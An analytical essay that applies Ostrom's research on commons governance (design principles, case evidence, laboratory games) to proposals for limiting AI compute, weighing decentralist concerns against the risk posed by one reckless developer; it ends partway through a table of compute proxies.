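# Polycentric commons governance as a model for limits on dangerous AI compute

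## Ostrom's commons and the question of limiting AI compute

Polycentric commons governance is a way of managing a shared resource in which the users make the rules, monitor one another and penalize those who break them. Many partly independent bodies, from village committees to national courts, each handle problems at their own scale. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) built the theory from studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals, and shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for it. Her central finding was that communities often limit their own use of such resources, sometimes for centuries, without selling them off or handing them to a government.

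The finding bears on a dispute in AI governance over compute, the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run AI systems. Many proposals to prevent dangerous AI would limit compute, and the obvious enforcer is a state or an international agency. Decentralists distrust any such enforcer because they think power over technology should be spread widely rather than entrusted to one state, firm or agency. Ostrom's communities seem to offer an alternative, since they had real limits without a central authority running them. Whether that alternative could work for compute depends on what her evidence covers and how closely chips resemble shared resources such as fish.

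### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

Ostrom argued against an idea that the ecologist Garrett Hardin had made famous. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the gain from it but bears only a share of the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose the animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 2 of damage, which ten herders share equally. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he adds the animal, and the group is worse off by 1. Every other herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. A herder who holds back saves only a little grass, which his neighbours' animals then eat.

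Hardin called his remedy "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". His example was bank robbery, which society deals with by passing laws rather than appealing to the robber's conscience. He was writing about population growth, but readers applied his argument to resources of every kind, and many concluded that the choice was between dividing the commons into private property and putting it under state control.

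Ostrom (2008), in *The Challenge of Common-Pool Resources*, agreed with Hardin that people will overharvest a valuable resource if anyone may enter and take what they like. But Hardin had confused this situation, called open access, with a commons that a community owns jointly and governs. Many real pastures had members, seasons, quotas and fines. Ostrom wrote that it was too sweeping to conclude that ruin was inevitable.

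Thirty years after the essay, Hardin conceded part of the point. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998), he said his most serious mistake was omitting the adjective "unmanaged". But he still recognized only two kinds of managed commons, socialism and private enterprise, which excludes an irrigation community that elects its own water guard.

Hardin and Ostrom disagreed less than people often suggest. Both expected goodwill alone to fail where people have much to gain from taking more, and Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" is a fair description of a village that fines its own members. They disagreed about who can supply the coercion. Ostrom's work therefore gives little support to the hope that AI developers will hold back without penalties.

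### Common-pool resources and the eight principles

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and what one user takes is no longer there for others. Economists call goods with the second property subtractable. For example, any farmer above a groundwater basin can sink a well, and each litre he pumps is a litre less for his neighbours. A weather forecast is also hard to keep from people, but a million of them can use it without using it up, so it is a public good. A loaf of bread is subtractable but easy to keep from others, so it is a private good. The definition of a common-pool resource does not depend on who owns it. Governments, firms and communities all own such resources, and some, like most fish in the open ocean, have no owner.

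Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others to find out what separates lasting institutions from failed ones. Few of the studies recorded the same facts, so the team spent over two years on a coding manual and ended up with comparable data on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Ostrom could not show statistically which rules worked, as she had hoped, because the rules varied too much. The team counted 27 different rules for deciding who may use a resource and 112 for deciding what a user may take, and a rule that was associated with success in one place was associated with failure in another.

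She then moved up a level and looked for features that the long-lived systems shared and the failed ones lacked. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she called these features design principles. The name misleads a little, since no fisher or herder had them in mind as a design. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* gives two marks of the robust institutions they describe: the institution makes it likelier that the resource will last, and people go on complying with its rules across generations. In plain words the eight are:

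1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. **Fit.** The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. **Collective choice.** Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
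6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. **Right to organize.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested layers.** Where the resource is part of a larger system, smaller governing bodies sit within larger ones.

The principles work, if they work, through trust. Ostrom assumed that most people will hold back if they can see that others do. With clear boundaries, a fisher can trust that strangers will not take the fish he leaves, and with monitoring, he can see that his neighbours are keeping to the rules too. A small fine brings an offender back into line without driving him out, and he is more likely to obey a rule he helped to write. Without enough of these assurances, a sensible person goes back to taking as much as he can, as in Hardin's pasture.

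### How the principles have held up

The largest test of the individual principles is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which collected 91 studies that followed the book and drew 77 separate cases from the detailed ones. For each case, the review recorded whether the study reported lasting success or clear failure, and whether each principle was present or absent, leaving a blank where the study gave too little information. It split three of the principles into two parts each, making eleven items. The table shows how many of the successes and of the failures had each item. The last column gives the number of cases that fit the theory (success with the principle, failure without it) divided by the number that do not.

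| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures | Fitting cases per misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Boundary around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1B. Boundary around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
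| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4B. Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. All but nested layers were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and Cox and colleagues judged the set well supported. But the differences between the rows are large. Having monitors helps, and having monitors who answer to the users seems to matter much more. Of the 29 successes, 27 had such monitors, compared with only one in nine failures. Nested layers had the weakest support because most of the failures had them too.

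Eleven tests on one set of cases are likely to produce a false positive or two. Dividing the 5 percent cut-off by eleven, a standard but crude correction, leaves six items significant: the boundary around the users, both parts of fit, collective choice and both parts of monitoring. Graduated sanctions and nested layers are among those that no longer pass. The weaker support for nested layers is awkward for applying the model to AI, because they are its polycentric part and would have to extend a limit from one laboratory or country to the world.

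Ostrom wrote of the principles as a set, and Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) tested them as a set in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*. They recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries), with three coders per case. They also used a stricter standard for success, which required that the resource last and that its users be free of serious conflict and distrust. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 did not. The successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven items, and the failures had 4.3. Among irrigation systems, 30 percent of those with fewer than six items succeeded, compared with 86 percent of those with more than nine. The corresponding figures were 20 and 83 percent for forests, and 0 and 100 percent for fisheries.

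Baggio and colleagues then looked for combinations of principles associated with success and found that no single principle was enough. The two parts of fit came closest to being necessary across all cases. Graduated sanctions came next, so they appeared more important here than in the case-by-case count. The importance of the other principles varied with the resource: knowing who belongs to the group mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay put, such as forests. These results are fragile because only 27 of the 69 cases had complete data, and the combinations associated with success changed when the researchers filled every gap first as "absent" and then as "present". The study is also not an independent replication, since its cases are a subset of those in the earlier review.

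These cases may overrepresent successful institutions. Fieldworkers go to villages that have an institution worth describing, so the literature contains less about communities that never organized, or that stripped their forest before anyone came to study them. The data partly address this concern, since clear failures make up between 24 and 53 percent of the cases behind each row of the table, and 11 of the 44 fishing groups in Ostrom's own data had no organization at all. But nobody knows how many resources collapsed unrecorded, so the figures are better evidence of what distinguishes good institutions from bad ones than of how often users manage to build one.

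The support for Ostrom's principles does not appear to come from authors who admired her and found the principles wherever they looked. Of the 91 studies in the review, 60 set out to evaluate the principles and 31 happened to contain relevant evidence. On a scale of support from one to five, the deliberate evaluations averaged 3.60 and the other studies averaged 3.97. If allegiance to Ostrom were producing the result, one would expect the deliberate evaluations to show more support.

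The harder problem is that the evidence is correlational. Well-run communities may be better at everything, including monitoring. Causation can also run backwards, and the clearest example in Cox and colleagues concerns forest guards. A study of forests in the Kumaon Himalaya found that villages that hired a guard for more months had better forests. A later study of 95 community forests in India found that guards went with worse forests, and concluded that villagers hire guards when the forest is already in trouble. Data on which institutions exist at a given moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

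In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared fund that paid less per token as the group put more in. A group earned the most with 36 tokens in the fund. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and groups that could not communicate put in even more. When players could talk, they put in less and earned more, even though nothing enforced their promises. So communication causes restraint, at least among eight people playing for modest sums.

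The evidence is also strongest for groups of about eight people, and nearly all the cases are communities small enough for members to know one another. For AI, this small scale is the most important objection. Cox and colleagues report that several scholars doubt the principles carry over to larger systems. They admit they had no data to answer these doubts, though they thought it plausible that several of the principles would. The social scientist Paul Stern has since compared local and global commons on this point. Cox and colleagues also pass on a suggestion that the principles are symptoms of a deeper trait of the successful groups. These were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", people who needed one another in many ways and could not easily leave. Closeness to markets tends to weaken such groups, because it makes members less dependent on the resource and on each other.

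Ostrom thought global arrangements were harder than local ones. She and others used the term "roving bandits" for outside fleets whose high-powered boats stripped one coastal sea-urchin fishery after another, from Japan to Chile to Alaska, and moved on before local authorities could respond. A well-funded AI developer that can choose between countries is more like those fleets than like a villager who will need his neighbours' help at harvest.

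I think most of these scholars would agree that small, interdependent groups that meet most of Ostrom's principles usually keep their resource, and that groups that meet few of them usually lose it. For large groups of wealthy rivals, the principles are a list of questions to ask.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and people who want to limit dangerous systems mostly focus on compute. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the standard case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that four properties of compute make it easier to govern than the other inputs.

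Compute is detectable because training an advanced system takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to ship a chip and a data centre can refuse a customer, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run uses, then set numerical limits. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured them, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print their finest features.

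The physical side of the argument for limiting compute still looks sound in 2026. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes frontier models as the product of chip clusters that only a handful of firms and states can use, and whose energy use has become a measurable fraction of the world's electricity demand. Installations of that size are hard to hide. The link between the amount of computation and danger is weaker. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they can use more computation when running a finished model as well as when training it, so a limit on the size of a training run catches less than it once did. Low-communication training, in which machines in many places train one model and rarely exchange updates, could also make a large run look like several small ones.

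Two of the four properties fit poorly with Ostrom's theory. If sellers can easily refuse a buyer, compute fails the condition that exclusion be difficult, and it begins to look like a private good. Garrido-Merchán nonetheless treats compute as one layer of an AI commons, because a chip busy with one job is not free for another. But his examples, the United States National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers, pool compute so that more people can use it. A safety limit has the opposite purpose, and being good at sharing machine time may not help a community leave it unused.

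The other property is concentration. A limit is practical because so few firms and governments control the supply of chips, but a decentralist does not want those same firms and governments to have the power to cut off access.

### What decentralists fear, and two tests for a limit

The most obvious fear is that the power to limit compute will be abused. Whoever can refuse compute to a reckless laboratory can also refuse it to a competitor, a critic or a foreign country, and can demand to know what everyone is computing before allowing it. An agency set up for an emergency may find reasons to keep its powers afterwards, and the firms it regulates may end up steering its decisions. Hardware controls increase the concern. Garrido-Merchán takes up the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that technical architecture is itself a regulator. If a chip will not run without permission, its user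 cannot disobey first and argue in court later.

Decentralists also fear that a central authority will make honest mistakes, and the history of natural resources gives them some evidence. Ostrom recounts how Canada's fisheries department set quotas for northern cod using a flawed model and incomplete data. Local fishers in Newfoundland feared a collapse, but the department assured everyone that the stock was recovering. In 1992 it had to ban all fishing for the cod in Canadian waters. In the Turtle Islands of the Philippines, a local scheme had protected a rising share of turtle eggs for years. In 2001 a national law banned egg collection without regard to the local rules and without the means to enforce the ban. By one preliminary estimate, the share of eggs conserved fell from about 80 percent to 40 percent in about a year.

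Central authority sometimes works. The same Canadian department closed British Columbia's trawl fishery for groundfish in 1995 after a collapse, then reopened it with tradable quotas and onboard observers to record every catch, and catches stayed close to the quotas. But the cod and turtle cases show that when one body makes the rule for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone.

Some decentralists accept limits. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and one of the best-known decentralists, has proposed a way to pause most of the world's AI hardware. A limit has to pass two tests to be both acceptable to decentralists and worth having.

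- **Binding restraint.** The limit must hold a capable actor who would gain by breaking it. A pledge that a laboratory keeps until a rival pulls ahead fails, however sincere it was.
- **No single gatekeeper.** No one body may be able to grant, deny or abuse the power to compute. A world agency with sole control of a licence or a switch fails, however well it behaves at first.

Each test is easy to pass alone. Open access has no gatekeeper but also no restraint, while a sufficiently powerful state can impose restraint but becomes the gatekeeper. Passing both is harder, and Ostrom's work is relevant because some of the communities she studied come close. In the Maine lobster fishery, state law protects young and breeding lobsters and limits the number of traps, after much lobbying by the fishers. The fishers of each harbour decide who may set traps where, so neither the state nor any harbour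 runs the fishery alone. A fisher who cheats has to do so in waters that his neighbours also work, and simulations that Ostrom cites suggest that without this mutual watching the lobsters would have been overharvested, perhaps to the point of collapse.

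## What is shared: computing power or safety from catastrophe

Lobster fishers in Maine share a stock of lobsters, so each can see how a neighbour's extra trap affects him. It is less obvious what AI developers share. It could be compute, which a community could pool so that more people get to use it, or safety from catastrophe, which every dangerous project depletes a little. Only the second gives anyone a reason to leave chips idle, but it is much less like the fisheries and canals that Ostrom studied.

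### Compute as a resource to pool

Garrido-Merchán has worked out the first answer in detail. His taxonomy is a grid. Its five rows are the resources that go into AI: data, compute, trained models, knowledge (including the benchmarks and shared software the field relies on) and energy. Its eight columns are Ostrom's principles, treated as functions that an institution may or may not perform. An institution counts as a commons if a defined community sets its own rules for access, contribution and benefit, instead of taking them from an owner or a regulator. For example, hospitals that train a joint model without moving patient records off their own machines occupy part of the data and compute rows. They do well on boundaries and monitoring but badly on graduated sanctions, because they can do little to a misbehaving member except expel it.

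Much of what he classifies is digital, and copying a dataset leaves the original intact, so he has to explain how it could run out. He borrows from Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess on knowledge and argues that the scarce part is the labour of cleaning, documenting and hosting the data. He doesn't need this argument for compute, which he calls the most clearly rival of the layers. He also thinks a commons is hardest to sustain at this layer, because an owner who can easily meter a resource and refuse it to others will usually do so.

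Garrido-Merchán's two main cases are public programmes. The United States National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was designed to give researchers computing and data from several federal sources through a single portal. Its stated aims are to spur innovation, diversify the pool of talent, build capacity and advance trustworthy AI. He calls it a "state-anchored quasi-commons" because administrators, not users, decide who is eligible and how much each gets. The second case is the European Union's EuroHPC. A 2024 amendment to its rules set up "AI Factories" that offer its publicly owned supercomputers for AI training. He considers EuroHPC the clearest example of nested layers in compute, with national centres inside a Union-level body, though its users do not govern it either.

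He wants to close what he calls the compute divide, the gap between a few organizations with enormous clusters and everyone else. His best success story is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an open collaboration of researchers trained on a public supercomputer and released for others to use. From the standpoint of a safety limit, BLOOM is one more training run. It was almost certainly harmless, but a programme designed to produce more training runs will not reduce their number.

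A pooled facility could in principle restrain dangerous AI development, because the committee that allocates machine time can refuse it to a project that looks dangerous. But the refusal would bind only people who need public machines, and Garrido-Merchán puts academic and public-interest users orders of magnitude below the frontier in computing power. The developers most able to build something dangerous own their clusters or rent them commercially, so a shared supercomputer would fail the test of binding restraint even with excellent rules.

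A more basic problem with treating compute as the shared resource is that leaving it unused does not replenish it. Fishers hold back because the fish they leave will breed, giving them more to catch next year. Unused chip time is lost, and the chip still ages. A community that shared only compute would have good reasons to take turns but no reason to stop, so the reason for a limit has to come from what the computation might do to other people.

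### Safety as the thing that runs out

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, wrote that emerging technologies create "risk commons." The term fits AI reasonably well if it means a risk of harm that each developer adds to and everyone bears.

Strictly speaking, safety from catastrophe is a public good, like a weather forecast, rather than a common-pool resource, because one person's safety takes nothing away from anyone else's. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) classes risk reduction as a global public good and predicts that the world will supply too little of it. The problem is most urgent, according to the article, where one group alone can develop and use a technology with worldwide effects.

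The room for more risk can run out, and in this sense the analogy with a fishery holds. Air has a similar limit, since people breathe it without using it up, but it can take only so much smoke. Suppose the world were willing to accept a 2 percent chance of catastrophe from AI. Each project would use up part of that 2 percent, and a single project that used all of it would leave nothing for the rest.

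The comparison fails once the limit is exceeded. Overfishing eventually stops the fishers, even if it ruins them first, because an empty lagoon yields no catch. But a developer who starts work after the allowance is used up can train a model exactly as well as before. Nothing in the developer's own results shows that the limit has been passed, and the product may sell better than ever.

An accident may also harm people who had no part in the activity. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the grass on sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, became radioactive. Scientists told the farmers to keep their flocks out of the valleys, which the farmers knew was impractical because the pastures had no fences. *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009) uses the case to show that experts can be wrong where local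 people are right, a point decentralists also make. But the case shows at least as well that the harm can fall on outsiders. The farmers got no electricity from the reactor and had no say in how its operators ran it, so giving the operators more self-government would not have helped them.

In the fisheries Ostrom studied, the people who overfish are mostly the same people who later go hungry. A large enough AI catastrophe would also harm the developers, so they have some reason to be careful. But a developer who keeps the profit from a risky project and shares the harm with billions of people has the same incentive to go ahead as Hardin's herder, who keeps the gain from each extra animal and shares the damage to the pasture.

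Developers do share the public's willingness to let them operate, and a careless rival could deplete it. American nuclear power is the obvious precedent, though its decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Stern and colleagues recount that utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974 and ordered none after 1978. Local opposition had already grown during the 1970s, and evidence cited by Stern and colleagues suggests that people were responding mainly to what they had learned about the risks, and partly to a dread of anything nuclear. An industry can apparently lose public tolerance without a disaster. That gives careful developers a selfish reason to watch careless ones, just as fishers have reason to watch one another, but only if the public blames the whole industry and the industry survives its first serious accident.

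### Village commons, global commons and AI

Stern examines how far Ostrom's principles for village commons apply to global ones. He begins with six features that her local cases tend to share, and contrasts those cases with global resources such as the climate and the oceans. The last column of the table extends the comparison to the developers of the most advanced AI systems.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
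|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forest, watershed or fishing ground | The planet | Training in a few places, possible harm anywhere |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions | A handful of firms and states |
| Awareness of the damage | Taking the resource is the purpose | Damage is a side effect that users rarely notice | Risk is a side effect of building a product |
| Who gains and who loses | Mostly the same people | Often people in different countries or generations | Developers and customers gain, and anyone may lose |
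| Culture and institutions | Shared | Mixed | Similar engineering, rival firms, rival governments |
| Learning from experience | Good, because the resource recovers within a generation and behaves predictably | Limited, because damage lasts and there is only one planet | Good for small failures, impossible for the worst one |

AI looks better in this table than the climate does. Its developers are few enough to meet in one room, and they know what they are building, even if they disagree about the danger. Stern's problem of making billions of drivers aware of their effect on the atmosphere hardly arises for AI. This advantage will shrink if cheaper training increases the number of capable developers.

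AI compares worst on the fourth row, which Stern regards as the source of the hardest problems in governing global resources. The main users of fossil fuels are large organizations with strong short-term reasons to continue, and parts of the American coal and oil industries responded to climate science by helping to organize opposition to it. Many are also global companies that can escape the damage, or the rules, by moving to another country. AI developers have the same options. A small group with a shared interest in continuing may become very good at governing itself for its own benefit.

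The sixth row matters because Ostrom's communities reached their rules by trial and error, often over generations. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) distinguishes ordinary commons tragedies, which societies can learn from experience to overcome, from rare catastrophes, which people neglect because they misperceive them. A village that overfishes has some bad seasons and can then change its rules. Nobody can count on smaller harms coming before an AI catastrophe. They may well come first, since a system that could do great harm will probably have predecessors that do less, but that depends on how the technology develops, and no institution can guarantee it.

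Stern then goes through the eight principles, giving a verdict on each for global resources and for technological risks together.

| Principle | Does it transfer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | A line around users of the whole planet means little |
| Fit | Possibly | Too many conditions to specify, and no world sovereign to enforce rules |
| Collective choice | Yes | Too many people, and the winners are not the losers |
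| Monitoring | Yes | The biggest users can measure best but gain by under-reporting |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | The parties may live under different legal systems |
| Conflict resolution | Yes | No common political system, and some of the parties are not yet born |
| Right to organize | Yes | Local bodies can push their costs onto outsiders |
| Nested layers | Yes | Lower levels need knowledge and resources as well as permission |

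Stern gives six of the eight principles a "yes", meaning that they are still worth having, but in most of these rows he expects the principle to be much harder to put into practice. His verdicts are reasoned judgments rather than test results. Ostrom derived her principles from successful cases, and Stern says that global commons do not offer many of those.

Stern's verdicts also fit the case evidence poorly. He rejects only clear boundaries, yet a boundary around the users was among the best-supported principles in the review by Cox and colleagues. (He allows that countries can serve as boundaries for enforcing an agreement, and it may be easier to draw a boundary around chips than around carbon dioxide.) He also wants monitors who are independent of the users and answer to everyone affected, because a company that emits carbon has a strong incentive to under-report it. This is sensible,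 but the village evidence can't be counted in its favour, because it comes from nearly the opposite arrangement, in which monitors answer to the users.

Stern's change to the right to organize is the one decentralists will like least. He argues that local self-rule can be counterproductive where local actors can shift the damage onto others, and that it may be necessary to restrict their autonomy in some respects while allowing it in others. An AI developer that writes its own rules, or a small country that hosts one, is such an actor. Stern wants higher levels of governance to delegate power and supply the knowledge that lower levels lack, and does not conclude that a world authority should take over. He also mentions that publicity about good and bad conduct can influence even a large multinational through its customers and investors.

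Stern adds four principles for problems on this scale: invest in science, combine the science with broad public deliberation, plan for the rules to change, and use several kinds of institution. He also cites a climate proposal that suggests what a rule for AI might look like. It would replace emission targets for a particular year with a total budget for, say, 40 years, because carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet for at least a millennium. An allowance for AI risk would work in the same way. Regulators can't count risk as they count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they can count compute, which is a rough substitute at best.

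### What one cheat costs a fishery

Stern's comparison does not cover how much damage a single rule-breaker does, which is where the two kinds of commons differ most. The laboratory game that Ostrom and her colleagues ran can supply numbers for the fishery, or for any resource that declines gradually. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1999) describes the game's rules.

Eight players have 25 tokens each. A token that a player keeps out of the pool earns 5 points. If the players put X tokens into the pool altogether, it pays out 23X − 0.25X² points, divided in proportion to what each put in. The surplus from using the pool is this amount minus the 5X points that the same tokens would have earned outside:

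surplus = 18X − 0.25X²

The surplus is largest, at 324 points, when X is 36, or 4.5 tokens per player. Players who reason like Hardin's herder will go up to 8 tokens each, where none of them can gain by changing only his own number. X is then 64 and the surplus is 128 points, about 40 percent of the maximum.

Real players who could not talk got 37 percent of the maximum when each had 10 tokens. With 25 tokens each, they got −3 percent, so they would have been slightly better off ignoring the pool. When players could talk before each round, they got nearly 100 percent with 10 tokens and 62 percent with 25. They broke their agreements in 5 percent of decisions with 10 tokens and 13 percent with 25, where cheating was more tempting. Later versions let players fine each other.

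So the agreements were well worth having even though people cheated. The equation shows why. Suppose seven players keep to 4.5 tokens each, or 31.5 in all, and the eighth chooses the number that earns him the most points, which is 20.25. The total is then 51.75 tokens, and the surplus is about 262 points, or 81 percent of the maximum.

The cheat gets about 103 points of surplus instead of 41, while each of the others falls from 41 to 23. That is still more than the 16 they would each get if everyone acted only for himself, so they have a reason to keep the agreement going while they deal with him. He also has a reason to stop before he runs out of tokens, because using more than 20.25 would reduce his own surplus.

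A fishery can therefore survive one or two cheats, and Ostrom's principles seem to depend on this. Small fines for first offences and patience from neighbours are reasonable when the resource will still be there next year.

### What one reckless developer costs everyone

Now replace the fishery with a risk that either happens or doesn't. Suppose there are 20 developers, and each has some chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the world escapes only if every one of the 20 projects goes well, so

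total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₀)

where p₁ is the first developer's chance of causing the catastrophe, and so on. All the probabilities here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Developers | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 20 at 0.1 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 19 at 0.1 percent, one at 10 percent | 11.7 percent |
| 19 at zero, one at 10 percent | 10.0 percent |
| 20 at 10 percent | 87.8 percent |
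| 40 at 0.1 percent | 3.9 percent |

One defector makes the danger almost six times as large. The other 19 can hardly reduce it by being more careful, since even shutting down altogether would only lower the total from 11.7 to 10 percent. In the fishery, by contrast, seven cooperators out of eight were enough to preserve most of the benefit.

Partial restraint still helps. If the 19 had behaved like the defector, the risk would have been 88 percent, so their restraint removed most of it. But the remaining risk can be unacceptable. A limit on catastrophic risk may need nearly full compliance, whereas the village evidence is mostly about institutions that did well despite modest cheating.

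In the last row, doubling the number of careful developers roughly doubles the risk. The compute commons described earlier would therefore work against limits on dangerous systems if it spread the ability to train them. The conflict is small at present, because users of public supercomputers are so far behind the frontier that 0.1 percent would be much too high a figure for them.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the defector is a hundred times as dangerous as the rest. If the defector's risk is only 0.5 percent, the total risk is 2.4 percent instead of 2.0, and the group can tolerate the defector about as easily as fishers can tolerate a cheat. The fishery is therefore a fairly good guide if the developers' risks are similar and small, but a bad one if most of the danger comes from the least careful developer.

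It is also doubtful that developers would fail independently, because they hire from the same pool of people and copy each other's methods. One mistaken idea about safety could make all of them fail. In the extreme case where they fail together or not at all, 20 developers with a 0.1 percent risk each have a total risk of 0.1 percent. The number of developers would then not matter, and the riskiest one would matter even more.

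Developers also react to one another, which the model does not include. Suppose the defector's speed frightens the other 19 into cutting corners, raising each one's risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. The total risk would then rise to 25.6 percent. A limit that everyone trusted would prevent this, and I'd guess Ostrom's account of trust applies to AI more directly here than anywhere else.

But reactions can also count against a limit. Careful developers may build defences, such as systems that find and repair weak points in software before an attacker uses them. If the 19 did more work, each doubling their own risk to 0.2 percent but halving the danger from the defector to 5 percent, the total risk would be 8.5 percent, down from 11.7. This is the best argument against a limit that binds only the people willing to accept it. It depends on defence working that well, and for some kinds of catastrophe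 defence may not work at all.

The model also leaves out time. If the figures are annual and nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 18 percent for 20 careful developers and 71 percent for the group with one defector. Even a low annual risk adds up over decades. But things would change, because people would learn from near misses and smaller accidents.

AI also causes many harms short of catastrophe, such as fraud, spam and strain on local electricity supplies. These harms worsen gradually, and any restraint reduces them a little. The fishery is the better model for them, and Ostrom's methods are more likely to work.

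### Danger thresholds that nobody can locate

A third possibility, between a pool that declines gradually and a risk spread over separate projects, is a shared resource that survives until use passes some point and then collapses. *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1991) added this danger to the laboratory game, so that heavy use might destroy the pool for good. Where the predicted level of use carried more than a negligible chance of destruction, the players destroyed the pool in every case, usually quickly. Some versions also had a completely safe pattern of use that would have earned the players nearly the maximum, and no player could have gained by abandoning it alone. Even in those versions, the risk of losing the pool did not lead the players to settle on the safe pattern.

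Other experiments give more reason for hope, but only when people know the threshold for catastrophe. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that would cost every member dearly. When players knew the threshold, meaning how much the group had to contribute, they usually reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss changed little, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

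Suppose, for example, that ten countries can each pay up to 10 to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 20, and they know that a total of 50 will prevent it. If nine of them have paid 5 each, the tenth saves itself 20 by paying 5, so it pays. If the other nine have paid nothing, the tenth can't reach 50 alone and has no reason to try. An agreement to pay 5 each therefore more or less enforces itself, provided that each country trusts the others to pay.

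Now suppose the necessary total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The average is still 50, but each unit a country pays now lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.2 to the country and costs it 1, so no country pays, even though the same reduction would be worth 2 to the ten countries together. Uncertainty about the total has turned a problem of trust back into Hardin's tragedy of the commons.

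Better measurement could reverse this. If research narrowed the range to between 45 and 55, each unit paid within that range would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and save the country that paid it an expected 2 units, so paying would again be in each country's own interest. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar effect in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups nearly always failed when the range of possible thresholds was wider than a certain point, but often succeeded when it was narrower.

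These are games for modest sums of money, and governments and large firms may behave better or worse than people in a laboratory. But the reasoning behind the result is simple enough that it probably carries over, and AI is the unfavorable case because nobody knows how much compute makes a training run dangerous, and the amount changes as methods improve. Stern warns that users of a poorly understood resource will be tempted to act as if the most optimistic projection were correct. An AI developer with a competitor close behind is unusually tempted to do so.

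A legal compute threshold determines when a rule applies, but this uncertainty about where danger begins remains. Developers who disagree about how dangerous a run would be can still agree on whether it exceeded a stated size, and their rivals can check. This lets them make definite promises to one another, but the threshold gives a developer who thinks it is too cautious no selfish reason to keep those promises.

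## Drawing the boundary: which chips count and who decides

A fishing community's boundary keeps outsiders from taking the fish that members leave in the water. The boundary can stay the same for generations because the bay does not move and a trap catches about as much from one year to the next.

A boundary for compute has to separate dangerous computing from the far larger amount that is harmless, and keep doing so as chips and methods change. It also has to specify who makes the rules. Garrido-Merchán restates Ostrom's first principle for AI by saying that we must define both the pooled resource and who belongs to the community that governs it.

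### What a limit can count

Fisheries usually restrict things that are easy to see, such as traps, seasons and lobster size, rather than limiting harm to the stock directly. Limits on AI need similar proxies, and there are four main candidates.

| What the limit counts | Example | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 10²⁵ in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Better methods, and more computing when people use the model |
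| Chips in one cluster | Proposed registration above 16 H100s | Faster chips, and training spread over several clusters |
| Electric power at one site | A cap in megawatts | More efficient chips, and training spread over several sites |
| Money spent on training | $100 million in California's SB 1047 bill | Falling prices and better methods |

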